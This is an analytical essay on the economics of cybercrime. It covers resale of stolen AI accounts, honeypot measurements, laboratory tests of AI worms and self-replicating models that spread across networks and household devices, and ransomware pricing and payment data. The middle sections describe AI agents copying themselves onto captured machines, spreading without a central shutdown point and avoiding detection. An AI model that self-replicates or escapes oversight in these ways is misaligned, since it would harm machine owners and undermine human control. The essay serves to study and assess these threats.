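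The lower figure is probably more accurate. The average request involved about 16,700 tokens, and chat replies are usually much shorter than that. In a long role-play, the software typically resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so most of the tokens are input.

Sysdig didn't know how many people had paid, but the statistics page showed 18 people using the proxy at that moment, which allows a rough guess. If 18 was typical and each buyer was active for one hour a day, there were 18 × 24 = 432 buyers. Each paid the equivalent of $1 a day, so the seller would have earned about $1,980 over the period. The table shows how the result changes with the hours each buyer was active.

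| Hours per buyer per day | Buyers | Seller's income | Victims' cost per dollar earned, all input | Victims' cost per dollar earned, half output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 864 | $3,960 | $5.50 | $12.50 |
| 1 | 432 | $1,980 | $11 | $25 |
| 3 | 144 | $660 | $33 | $75 |

One hour a day seems plausible, since the 18 active users would then each have sent about one request a minute. My best guess is a victim-to-attacker cost ratio between 10 and 25, well below the ratios for cloud mining and spam. The ratio could easily fall outside that range if the active users were counted at a quiet or busy moment. Some of the keys may also have come from free trials or paying customers, in which case the victims lost less.

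The ratio also depends on whose loss we count. The list price includes the AI company's profit margin, so if the company cancels the customer's bill, the total loss is only what it spent serving the requests. If that is 40% of the list price, the loss falls by 60% and a ratio of 11 becomes about 4. In METR's case, the $600,000 is the list price of credits that METR hadn't bought, so the real loss was what the AI company spent serving the thieves.

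### Selling the access or using it

Resale prices help explain why thieves have become interested in AI accounts. Mining earns a thief about 2 cents for each dollar added to the victim's cloud bill. A dollar of AI use brings in 40 to 60 cents at silver.inc's prices, or perhaps 4 to 9 cents through the flat-fee proxy, before the seller's own costs. However, a proxy operator has to find customers, whereas a miner can always sell the coins.

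These prices also show how much money an attacker gives up by using stolen AI access for an attack instead of selling it. If an AI model does 10 cents' worth of work on each target, as in the earlier examples, an attacker who could have sold that use by the token gives up 4 to 6 cents. The same use earned less than a cent on the flat-fee proxy. A target worth 50 cents would be worth attacking in both cases, but one worth 3 cents would not be if the attacker had customers who paid by the token.

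The attacker gives up this income only if the account is already running at its limit. Accounts can reach that limit quickly. In May 2026, according to CrowdStrike, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through one cloud account in two minutes before the provider slowed the traffic. Most of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's customers. The intruder also sent tiny test messages, apparently to check that the service was still working.

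CrowdStrike didn't report the victim's bill in this case, and the number of requests isn't enough to estimate it reliably. At the proxy's higher cost of 37 cents a request, the requests would have cost about $74,000. But some returned error messages, which providers normally don't charge for, and the others may have been much shorter than the long role-plays on the proxy.

### What decoys and security companies leave out

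Researchers also measure this trade with honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Pillar's decoys imitated AI servers that their owners had left open to the internet, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 sessions a day, which implies about 36 days of recording, but a fuller version of their report gives the period as 40 days, which works out to 875 a day.

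Not all of those sessions came from silver.inc. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Many sessions may have been only scans. The decoys also imitated machines that companies run themselves, where a thief uses electricity and processor time but nobody is billed for tokens. So multiplying the 35,000 sessions by a typical bill would not give the total loss.

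Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a cheaper decoy, a hobbyist's computer that answered each request with one of 500 stored responses. It received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at AI systems. In the last week there were 175 active attempts to hijack the model, or about one in 150 of that week's requests if traffic was steady.

By the third week, one scanning tool had begun sending simple abstract questions to check whether a real model was answering. Decoys may therefore miss the more careful thieves, but they also exaggerate the threat by counting scans as attacks. They can show how often someone tries to get in, but not what share of real accounts thieves get into or how much the thieves earn.

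Sysdig, Pillar, CrowdStrike, Okta and Kaspersky all sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicize alarming figures. The appendix to Sysdig's 2025 report lists possible monthly costs of abuse for seven providers, including nearly $13 million for IBM's language service, but most of these estimates came from the free version of ChatGPT. Using worst-case bills raises the ratio of victims' costs to thieves' earnings. Using advertised resale prices can lower it by overstating earnings, because sellers may find few buyers at those prices.

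CrowdStrike found that cost harvesting was the most common way of damaging AI systems, but some of the cases it counted under that label may be ordinary theft. The only one it describes in detail is the resale operation from May, in which running up the victim's bill seems to have been a side effect and not the aim.

The AI and cloud companies could settle much of this, because they know how many customers dispute charges, how large the disputed sums are, and how much they refund.

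## Laboratory tests of AI worms that run on the machines they infect

A worm that installs an open-weight model on the machines it infects can run without a stolen AI account, which stops working once the owner or the AI company notices the theft and cancels the key. The main public evidence on what such a worm could do, and what it would cost its operator, comes from prototypes that researchers have tested in closed laboratories.

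In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the skills an AI model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computers, moving its own files to them and staying running there. They concluded that none of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat, although the models completed many of the steps and were improving quickly. In 2026, researchers in Toronto, at Palisade Research and at Anthropic reported much stronger results.

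### A week on a network of 33 machines

Older worms such as WannaCry carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they use stops them. Guan and colleagues tested whether a small open-weight model could devise a different attack for each machine. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices, and planted at least one known weakness in each. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of the worm and let it run for seven days without intervening.

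The model was from 2025 and fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The worm was designed so that captured machines with a GPU would run the model for copies of the worm on machines without one. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, Guan and colleagues checked directly which machines it controlled, rather than relying only on its logs.

| Average result after seven days | Machines | Share of the 33 |
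|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machine ran its own copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues say that the worm gained control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the 23.1 machines it controlled divided by the 31.3 whose weakness it had identified, not by the total number of machines.

Only 44% of individual attempts gained control of the target, and faulty code caused two-thirds of the failures. The worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the figure at roughly 37%. The worm captured an average of 23.1 machines per run, so at a 44% success rate it must have made about 52 attempts per run, or seven or eight a day.

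Guan and colleagues also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the AI model's training ended. Given the published descriptions of the flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. In Schechter and Smith's model, an attacker who can exploit new flaws this quickly has less reason to leave small firms alone.

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network because each target needed hundreds of calls to the model. It spread at a roughly steady rate at first, then slowed when mostly difficult machines were left. The spread might have sped up if each captured GPU had added computing power, but Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all their experiments, so they ran the model for every copy of the worm on a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

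The worm never had to get through a seven-day run using only the computing power it had stolen during that run. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have spread faster than it could for an attacker who started with one suitable machine.

### Do repeated attempts succeed?

In models of deterrence, the value of protection depends heavily on whether a failed attack could succeed if repeated. This worm's attacks often could, because another copy tried the same machine again later, reasoning from scratch and possibly taking a different route. Copies also shared the passwords they found, so capturing one machine could make others easier to capture.

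But the chance of success differed from machine to machine. When Guan and colleagues averaged the success rates of individual machines, they got 52% for published software flaws and 55% for other weaknesses, such as poor configuration. These averages are higher than the 44% overall rate because that rate counts all attempts equally, and difficult machines had more failed attempts.

How much retries can achieve depends on whether the chance of success varies between machines. The table compares a network where every attempt has a 44% chance of success with one where attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the machines and 8% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for a first attempt is the same in both.

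| Attempts on each machine | Captured if all are at 44% | Captured if half are at 80% and half at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 78% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 91% |

In the second network, a machine in the harder half survives five attempts about two times in three. The attacker needs more than 12 attempts on average to capture one of these machines and makes seven or eight a day across the whole network, so the owner has some time to notice. Ebel and Mitra advise spending nothing on protection when attacks are very cheap, but they assume that the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. Protection that only lowers the odds of capture can therefore still be worth buying against a slow worm.

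### Copying a model from server to server

In tests published in May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave AI agents access to machines with planted flaws and measured how often they broke in and installed a working copy of a model. Basckeira (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81%, while GPT-5.4 and a smaller Qwen model running on one GPU each achieved 33%. In one run, an agent based on Qwen moved through servers in several countries.

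Qwen's 33% is most relevant to a self-sufficient worm, because criminals can download Qwen but can't install Claude Opus 4.6 on a captured machine. Opus's 81% gives some idea of what open-weight models may achieve once they catch up.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security specialists doubted that a large model could spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is weaker for small models. The Toronto model fitted into 80 gigabytes of memory, and an office network running at one gigabit per second can move 80 gigabytes in about 11 minutes. The same transfer would take almost nine hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

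### Television boxes

On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported tests on much weaker hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, since no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second.

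The test of spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller models could do single steps but not the whole sequence. When copies of these smaller models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

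The test had two large simplifications. The imitation devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it.

Zhou and Freeman expect a real worm to double in size every few days. That seems possible only if the devices are very easy to enter. At 0.39 tokens a second, 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an attempt on one target required 300 model calls that each produced 500 tokens, it would take four and a half days, not counting the time the model needs to read its instructions. At the Toronto success rate of 44%, capturing the 15 boxes needed for a second group would take about five months. Devices without a login should need far fewer calls, so their estimate may hold for those devices but not for better-protected ones.

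A worm could avoid splitting the model by using one small enough for a single television box, but very small models make simple mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a model with a billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as each box has. He gave it a list of three devices to control, and it reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist.

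### Is the cost of another victim really zero?

Guan and colleagues say that the attacker's marginal cost per infection is zero because the worm runs on stolen computing power. They conclude that every machine on the internet becomes a potential target, if only as a base for the next attack. The attacker does avoid paying for computing power on each new machine, but the zero-cost claim leaves out several other costs.

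Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's success mostly to the software they wrote around the model, which took a team of researchers to develop. If a criminal version took four skilled people a year to develop and cost $400,000, an attacker who sold each captured machine for 15 cents, roughly the American price in 2011, would have to capture 2.7 million machines to recover the money. An attacker who made $1,000 from each infected company would need to infect 400. A criminal who copied somebody else's worm would pay much less. Guan and colleagues have withheld their code and the name of the model, which should keep imitators' costs up for a while.

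Machines that can run the model are also scarce. Five of the 33 test machines counted as GPU machines. A worm that moves from one company's network to the next, losing the old machines as their owners clean them up, must gain at least one working GPU machine per network on average to keep going. If it controls 70% of the GPU machines and can install the model on 69% of those, it gains about half a working machine for each GPU machine on a network. It therefore needs networks with more than two GPU machines on average, and more still if some networks are secure. Many small firms probably have none. Guan and colleagues reply that suppliers have shipped millions of suitable GPUs, and that ordinary computers are getting better at running AI models.

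The longer a worm takes to spread, the more likely it is to be detected. If each infected machine had a 2% chance per day of alerting its owner, and one alert led the company to clear its whole network, a worm that spread steadily through half of the 33 machines in five days would have a 43% chance of doing so undetected. If it took one day, the chance would be 85%. The slow pace found in Toronto therefore increases the attacker's risk of detection, even though the computing is free. For home devices, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that large transfers between devices that normally never communicate would be visible to internet providers, which could isolate the affected customers.

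Finally, the stolen GPUs have an opportunity cost. Guan and colleagues don't say in their main results how much GPU time each run took, so this is only a rough guess. If a run used five GPUs for a week, it would take 840 GPU-hours, worth $1,680 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or $82 for each of the 20.4 infected machines. A thief who could sell AI access from those GPUs at the 40% to 60% discounts that Cohen and Fogel found would give up $33 to $49 per infected machine. A thief who could only mine cryptocurrency would give up less than $2, assuming mining earns 2 cents per dollar of computing, based on Sysdig's figures.

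Any of these sums is small compared with the ransom a company might pay, but even $2 is far too much to spend on a hijacked camera that sells for less than a cent, unless the camera leads to something more valuable. A worm's operator who wanted to make money would have good reason to be selective, so free computing alone doesn't imply that every machine is now a target.

### Cheap computing or freedom from control?

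Paid computing is already cheap for many attacks. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that used a language model to carry out a ransomware attack for about $0.70 per run at commercial prices. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a much harder task in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses, at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the model some extra access at the start.

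If an attacker pays a 40% cash-out fee and has no costs besides computing, an attack that uses $0.70 of computing is profitable when the expected take is above $1.17, and one that uses $168 is profitable when it is above $280. Free computing would add only targets worth less than those amounts. If the attacker expects $10,000 from a company, $168 is less than 2% of the take, so stealing computing power to save it would hardly be worth the effort.

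Most criminals couldn't get the price the UK institute paid, however, because the institute ran its test with the model's safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company would risk refusals and a closed account, so the ways of running an attack differ in who can stop it as well as in who pays.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who pays for the computing | Who can stop it |
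|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, attacker's own account | Attacker | AI company |
| Commercial model, stolen account | Account holder or AI company | Account holder and AI company |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Attacker | Cloud company |
| Open-weight model on captured machines | Machines' owners | Each owner separately |

An attacker avoids AI companies' control mostly by using an open-weight model, which can run on a rented machine for a few dollars an hour. Guan and colleagues call vendors' safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, but those controls would be just as irrelevant to a worm whose model ran on rented machines. Capturing machines means the attacker doesn't need a cloud company either and leaves no record of payment. It also leaves no central point to shut down, since surviving copies of the worm can send their requests to other GPU machines and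 reinfect cleaned ones.

The attacker gives up some capability for this freedom. The Toronto worm's small model failed to take control of about ten of 33 deliberately weakened machines in a week, while the commercial model beat a hardened network in every run it finished. The two networks were too different for a precise comparison, but an attacker who can't get past a commercial model's safeguards probably still loses many targets. This loss will shrink as open-weight models improve.

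Saving money on computing is a poor reason to build a worm, and hijacked household devices show this most clearly. Stanciuc reports that all two million devices of the Kimwolf botnet would supply only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips. Renting 40 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $1,920 a day, or about a tenth of a cent per device per day. Nobody would assemble two million television boxes to save that much, but an attacker might do it to avoid being shut down. Renting the boxes to residential proxy networks probably pays better than running an AI model on them.

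### The sceptics and the researchers' replies

Every machine in the Toronto test had a weakness, and the worm could reach each one from any other. None ran antivirus or other defensive software. Guan and colleagues state these conditions, which limit how far the results apply to real companies. If only one machine in five had been vulnerable, and the worm had spread its 52 attempts evenly across all the machines, only about ten attempts would have been on vulnerable ones. At a 44% success rate, it would have captured four or five machines instead of 23. It would also have found only one vulnerable GPU machine on average, too few for it to keep supplying its own computing.

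Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a flat network, which they call a worst case, and say that even basic barriers between parts of the network would substantially reduce the worm's reach. Real defensive software might help more, but nobody has published a test of this worm against any.

Critics made similar points about the other two studies. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly likened Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), he said the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking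 or agency.

Kurtzer is right that the Anthropic test didn't involve breaking in, and that a model directing the work from a separate server isn't a self-sufficient worm. His objection about instructions matters less for the economics of crime, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. That objection also applies less to the Toronto study, where the worm had to find and exploit each weakness itself, although Guan and colleagues gave it special tools for installing its copies.

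Guan and colleagues reply that the limits of their test reflect the prototype's early stage and don't remove the threat. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left traces that monitoring software could look for. A criminal would presumably try to conceal it. The researchers also expect failures to become rarer as models get better at writing code. If a better model avoided half of the failures caused by faulty code and caused no new ones, the success rate per attempt would rise from 44% to about 62%. That would help the worm against weak machines, but it wouldn't show much about how the worm would fare against software designed to catch it.

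Zhou and Freeman wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at the historical rate. That result would show only that a small model could spread between devices that don't require a password.

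## Ransomware: payment records and pricing models

The person who will pay the most for the files on a hacked computer is often their owner. A company's order book, for example, may be worthless on a criminal market but valuable to the company. Ransomware encrypts the files so that nobody can read them without a key, then demands payment for the key. The attacker does not need an outside buyer or money mules.

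Ransomware uses the victim's own processor to encrypt the victim's files. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, trace the method to work by Adam Young and Moti Yung in about 1996. The software carries a public key, which can lock files but not unlock them, and the attacker keeps the matching private key, so taking the software apart doesn't help the victim. Early attackers often got this wrong. Victims of TorLocker, a 2014 strain, could recover the key themselves in more than 70% of cases. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, combined sound encryption with payment in Bitcoin, and many imitators followed.

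### Backups and the size of the ransom

The most a victim will pay depends on what it would lose by refusing. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models firms that choose how much effort to put into backups and an attacker who chooses whom to attack and what to demand. A firm that puts effort b into backups would lose L/b by refusing, where L is its loss at one unit of effort. It pays if the ransom is no more than L/b.

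Suppose a firm buys backup effort at $100 a unit. Ordinary disk failures cost it $10,000 divided by the number of units, and a ransomware attack would cost it $1 million divided by the same number. If the firm considers only disk failures, it chooses 10 units, so an attack would cost it $100,000 and it would pay any ransom up to that amount. Laszka and colleagues also allow for procrastination. A firm that gives future losses half their proper weight chooses about seven units and would pay up to $141,000.

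If the firm expects a 5% chance of a successful attack, it can either keep its 10 units of effort and plan to pay, or raise its effort to about 24 units and plan to refuse. With these numbers, planning to pay is cheaper if the ransom is below about $58,000. If the chance is 20%, the limit drops to about $36,000. More frequent attacks make backups a better investment, which lowers the price attackers can charge. But a firm that expects a ransom below the limit has no reason to improve its backups.

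The attacker in this model must recover the cost of developing the ransomware. If enough firms have good backups, the income no longer covers that cost and the attacker gives up, so each firm's backups help protect the others. Backups don't deter thieves who want the data itself, and many gangs now copy a victim's files and threaten to publish them, sometimes without encrypting anything.

### One price or many

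Hernandez-Castro and colleagues treat the criminal as a monopolist, the only seller of the decryption key. They asked 149 people at the University of Kent, mostly students, what their computer files were worth to them. From the compensation people said they would want, they calculated that a criminal who charged everyone the same would make the most money by asking for about £950. About 10% of victims would pay that, and the criminal would collect £99 per person attacked. Over 40% would pay a ransom of £150, but the criminal would collect only about £60 per person attacked.

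The exact price depends on a few respondents with high valuations, and the unsmoothed answers give £1,500. The more robust general result is that a gang may be charging the most profitable price even when most victims refuse to pay, so a low payment rate doesn't prove that the gang is failing.

An attacker can gain by charging victims different prices. In an invented example with ten victims, one values the files at $10,000, three at $2,000 each and six at $500 each.

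| Ransom | Victims who pay | Attacker's income | Value of files lost | Victims' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for everyone | 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| $2,000 for everyone | 4 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| $500 for everyone | 10 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Each victim's own valuation | 10 | $19,000 | $0 | $19,000 |

The attacker's best single price is $10,000. Tailored prices almost double the attacker's income and leave victims as a group no worse off than the single price would. The victim-to-attacker cost ratio falls from 1.9 to 1 even though the crime has become far more profitable, so a falling ratio is not always an improvement.

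Criminals can only sort victims roughly, for example by the number and type of their files. In the Kent survey, a separate price of about £100 for people who put a low value on their files would raise the criminal's income by about a third. It would also cut the average victim's loss by £30 to £50, because more people would get their files back. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expect the criminals' extra income to outweigh this benefit to victims.

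If the work of sorting and haggling cost $600 per victim in the example, the attacker would skip the six poorest and clear $13,600. If software did that work for $5 per victim, the attacker would pursue all ten and clear $18,950.

### When victims infect each other

Some ransomware spreads between unprotected machines, so each user's risk depends on whether others protect their machines. In *Economics of Ransomware*, August, Dao and Niculescu (2022) study this case with a software maker that sets the price of its product.

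A simplified model shows how a higher ransom can reduce an attacker's revenue. Suppose a security update costs each user $30 of time, and a user who skips it has a chance of infection equal to the share of users who skipped it. Everyone who is infected pays. If the ransom is $100, skipping and updating have the same expected cost when 30% of users skip. Out of 100 users, nine are infected, and the attacker collects $900. If the ransom is $300, only 10% skip, one user in 100 is infected, and the attacker collects $300. The higher ransom leads more people to update, which leaves fewer machines for the ransomware to infect.

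The working-paper version, *Economics of Ransomware Attacks* (August, Dao and Niculescu, 2019), reports that the software's market and its maker's profit can both grow as the ransom rises or as paying becomes less likely to undo the damage. The maker may therefore lose little when criminals become greedier or less reliable, and so have less reason to act against them. These results depend on users knowing roughly what an attack would cost them, which is a strong assumption.

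### What the payment records contain

Analysts total ransomware payments by working out which cryptocurrency wallets belong to gangs and adding up the transfers to them on public ledgers. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* puts payments in 2025 at $820 million, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. TRM Labs, a competitor, arrived at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Because both firms use the same ledgers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between estimates from separate data would be.

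Both totals are probably too low. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that firms like Chainalysis count only the payments they can attribute with near certainty, and raise old totals as they identify more wallets. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as its first estimate for 2025, so the 8% fall may disappear as the 2025 total is revised. Payments were roughly flat in 2025 while the number of victims named on the gangs' websites rose by 50%, so income per named victim fell by about a third.

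The other main sources are firms that help victims and surveys of victims. They give very different pictures of a typical payment.

| Source | Who is in the data | Typical payment | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments to wallets linked to gangs | $59,556 (median) | 28% |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Clients of one negotiating firm | $400,000 (median) | just over 20% |
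| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations by one security firm | $321,000 (average) | just under 21% |
| Sophos, early 2026 | 2,158 organizations hit in the previous year | $769,000 (median) | 48% of those with encrypted data |

Much of the spread arises because the sources cover different victims. A plumber who pays $2,000 to recover some invoices appears in Chainalysis's data but probably wouldn't hire a negotiator. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports GuidePoint's warning that it tends to see severe cases. GuidePoint also had only about six paying clients, too few to support strong conclusions. Sophos (2026) reports the payment rate only for victims whose data the attackers encrypted, and these victims have more reason to pay than those who face only a threat to publish.

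The share of victims who paid is hard to estimate because it requires a count of all attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives Chainalysis's payment rate as 63% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Coveware's rate was already between 25% and 36% throughout 2024, so most of the apparent drop probably comes from the counting method. Counts from the gangs' websites are also unreliable, because gangs repost old victims and some copy names from each other's lists.

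Coveware has the longest consistent series. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) shows the share of Coveware cases that ended in payment falling from 28% in early 2024 to a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026. Veeam, which owns Coveware and sells backup software, says the figures describe casework, not a representative sample. The 2026 amounts below come from Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The first-quarter amounts are calculated from the percentage changes, and the last column is the share of cases paid multiplied by the average payment.

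| Quarter of 2026 | Share who paid | Median payment | Average payment | Average income per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | $300,000 | $680,000 | $160,000 |
| Second | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,000 | $360,000 |
| Third | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,030,000 | $210,000 |

Gangs earned the most per case in the quarter when the fewest victims paid, because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep stolen files private. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues would expect this. A single quarter's median or average is therefore a poor guide to the trend.

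### Damage for each dollar paid

Sophos reports an average recovery cost of $1.7 million per attack and a median payment of $769,000. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, and 48% of those victims paid, which works out at about $207,000 per attack. Victims therefore spent roughly $8 on recovery for each dollar the attackers received. The true ratio is probably lower, because the average payment is usually well above the median. The ratio also leaves out losses to customers and suppliers, which can be large. Chainalysis cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the economic damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

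WannaCry is the extreme case, with $16,000 of damage for each dollar paid. Its operators asked most victims for $300, so their $250,000 of income represents at most about 830 payments, from more than 200,000 infected machines. Victims paid into a handful of shared Bitcoin addresses, so the operators couldn't reliably tell who had paid, and word soon spread that paying didn't bring files back.

WannaCry's ratio of damage to revenue illustrates a danger of worms. A worm that runs on its victims' machines costs its operator nothing to run, so it can keep doing damage long after it stops making money. The ratio is a poor guide to ordinary ransomware, whose operators need victims to keep paying.

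### Are smaller victims now worth attacking?

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Ransomware 3.0* that automation would make it profitable to attack victims who had been too small to bother with. Their prototype used a language model to search a computer, pick out the sensitive files, choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write the ransom note, for less than a dollar of computing. The prototype started on a machine the attacker had already entered, and the tests didn't cover negotiation or payment.

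The prediction assumes that gangs were concentrating on rich targets, with average payments above $2 million in 2025. But Chainalysis put the median payment that year at about $60,000, so criminals were already collecting from less wealthy victims without language models.

Evidence since then conflicts on whether gangs have shifted towards smaller or larger victims. Corsin Camichel, who tracks the gangs' websites, told Chainalysis that attackers had moved from a few large intrusions towards more attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The National CIO Review's *Cyber Extortion Picks Up Pace* reported that firms with annual revenue of $1 million to $5 million rose from 3.0% to 5.1% of victims whose revenue was known, while firms above $100 million fell from 13.9% to 9.5%. Yet the median size of victims in Coveware's data rose from 500 employees to 750 in the second quarter of 2026. The median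 payment in Chainalysis's data more than quadrupled in 2025, and The Record linked the increase to gangs concentrating on larger victims.

These findings can all be true because the websites mostly name victims who haven't paid, Coveware's data come from firms that can afford a negotiator, and Chainalysis counts only payments. Together, the findings suggest that gangs are attacking more small firms without collecting much more from them. That supports the prediction about attacks but not about profit. None of these sources separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

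Criminals can also buy access to a victim's network for less than before. Chainalysis, citing the firm Darkweb IQ, reports that the average price fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. If every purchase led to an attack and one victim in five paid, access would cost $2,195 per payment, down from $7,135. The new figure is less than 4% of the median payment. Making access free would add only victims who could pay less than about $2,200, unless it also saved much labour.

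The gang CL0P runs extortion campaigns in which each extra victim costs it almost nothing. It buys an unknown flaw in software that many companies use, steals data from as many of them as it can before anyone notices, and then tries to extort each one. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), the flaw behind its first such campaign, in 2021, reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. About a quarter of more than 100 victims paid, for a total probably in the tens of millions. In later campaigns the share who paid fell to about 20%, then 2.5%, and then to none that Coveware knew of. Extra victims still cost almost nothing, but without any payments the gang could not recover even the price of the flaw.

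Two other approaches have done better. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the Akira gang, which attacked many mid-sized firms, asked for less and got paid more often than average. Members of the Silent Ransom Group phoned law firms posing as technical support, and in some cases walked into the offices and copied files by hand. This method is hard to scale, but it produced some of the largest payments of 2026.

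### What limits the gangs' income

Negotiation takes time, and about half of the victims who paid in the Sophos survey paid less than the original demand. Software could take over much of this work, and Chainalysis reports that gangs were trying out AI negotiators in mid-2025. Automating negotiation would help gangs tailor their prices, but it wouldn't give a victim with good backups a reason to pay.

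Laundering seems to limit ransomware less than it limits bank fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the total of known ransom payments. Ransomware gangs are small customers in that market, so extra payments would hardly strain it, although launderers' fees still reduce the profit on each one.

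A gang's reputation matters more when it sells a promise to keep data private than when it sells a decryption key, because the victim can test a key at once. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. If publication would cost a firm $200,000, and the firm believed that paying would cut the chance of publication from 80% to 20%, it would pay up to $120,000. If it believed that the chance would fall only to 60%, it would pay no more than $40,000.

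Each gang that breaks its promises lowers what victims will pay other gangs. Cheap tools make this worse for the criminals by letting in newcomers with no reputation to protect. The National CIO Review reports that newer groups lasted a median of 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 months for the previous cohort. Coveware expects that some gangs may return to encryption or other disruption, whose results are more predictable.

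In *The economics of ransomware attacks* (2021), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that hackers would "overfish" the pool of victims until most institutions had to defend themselves. In 2025, total payments stayed flat while the number of attacks rose, which fits that prediction and Herley and Florêncio's earlier fishing model of phishing. If so, ransomware is now limited mainly by the number of victims with a good reason to pay. The evidence comes mainly from medium-sized and large firms, though, and households or very small businesses without backups may behave differently.

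### Should paying be illegal?

A firm deciding whether to pay a ransom compares the price with its own loss. It ignores the harm to later victims, which arises because the payment funds the gang and shows other criminals that ransomware is profitable. Suppose a firm can pay $400,000 to avoid a $1 million loss, saving $600,000. If each further dollar of ransom comes with $8 of recovery costs, as in the Sophos figures, the payment does more harm than good once each dollar paid leads to more than about 19 cents of extra ransom from later victims. Nobody has measured that amount, and much of the dispute over banning ransom payments depends on it.

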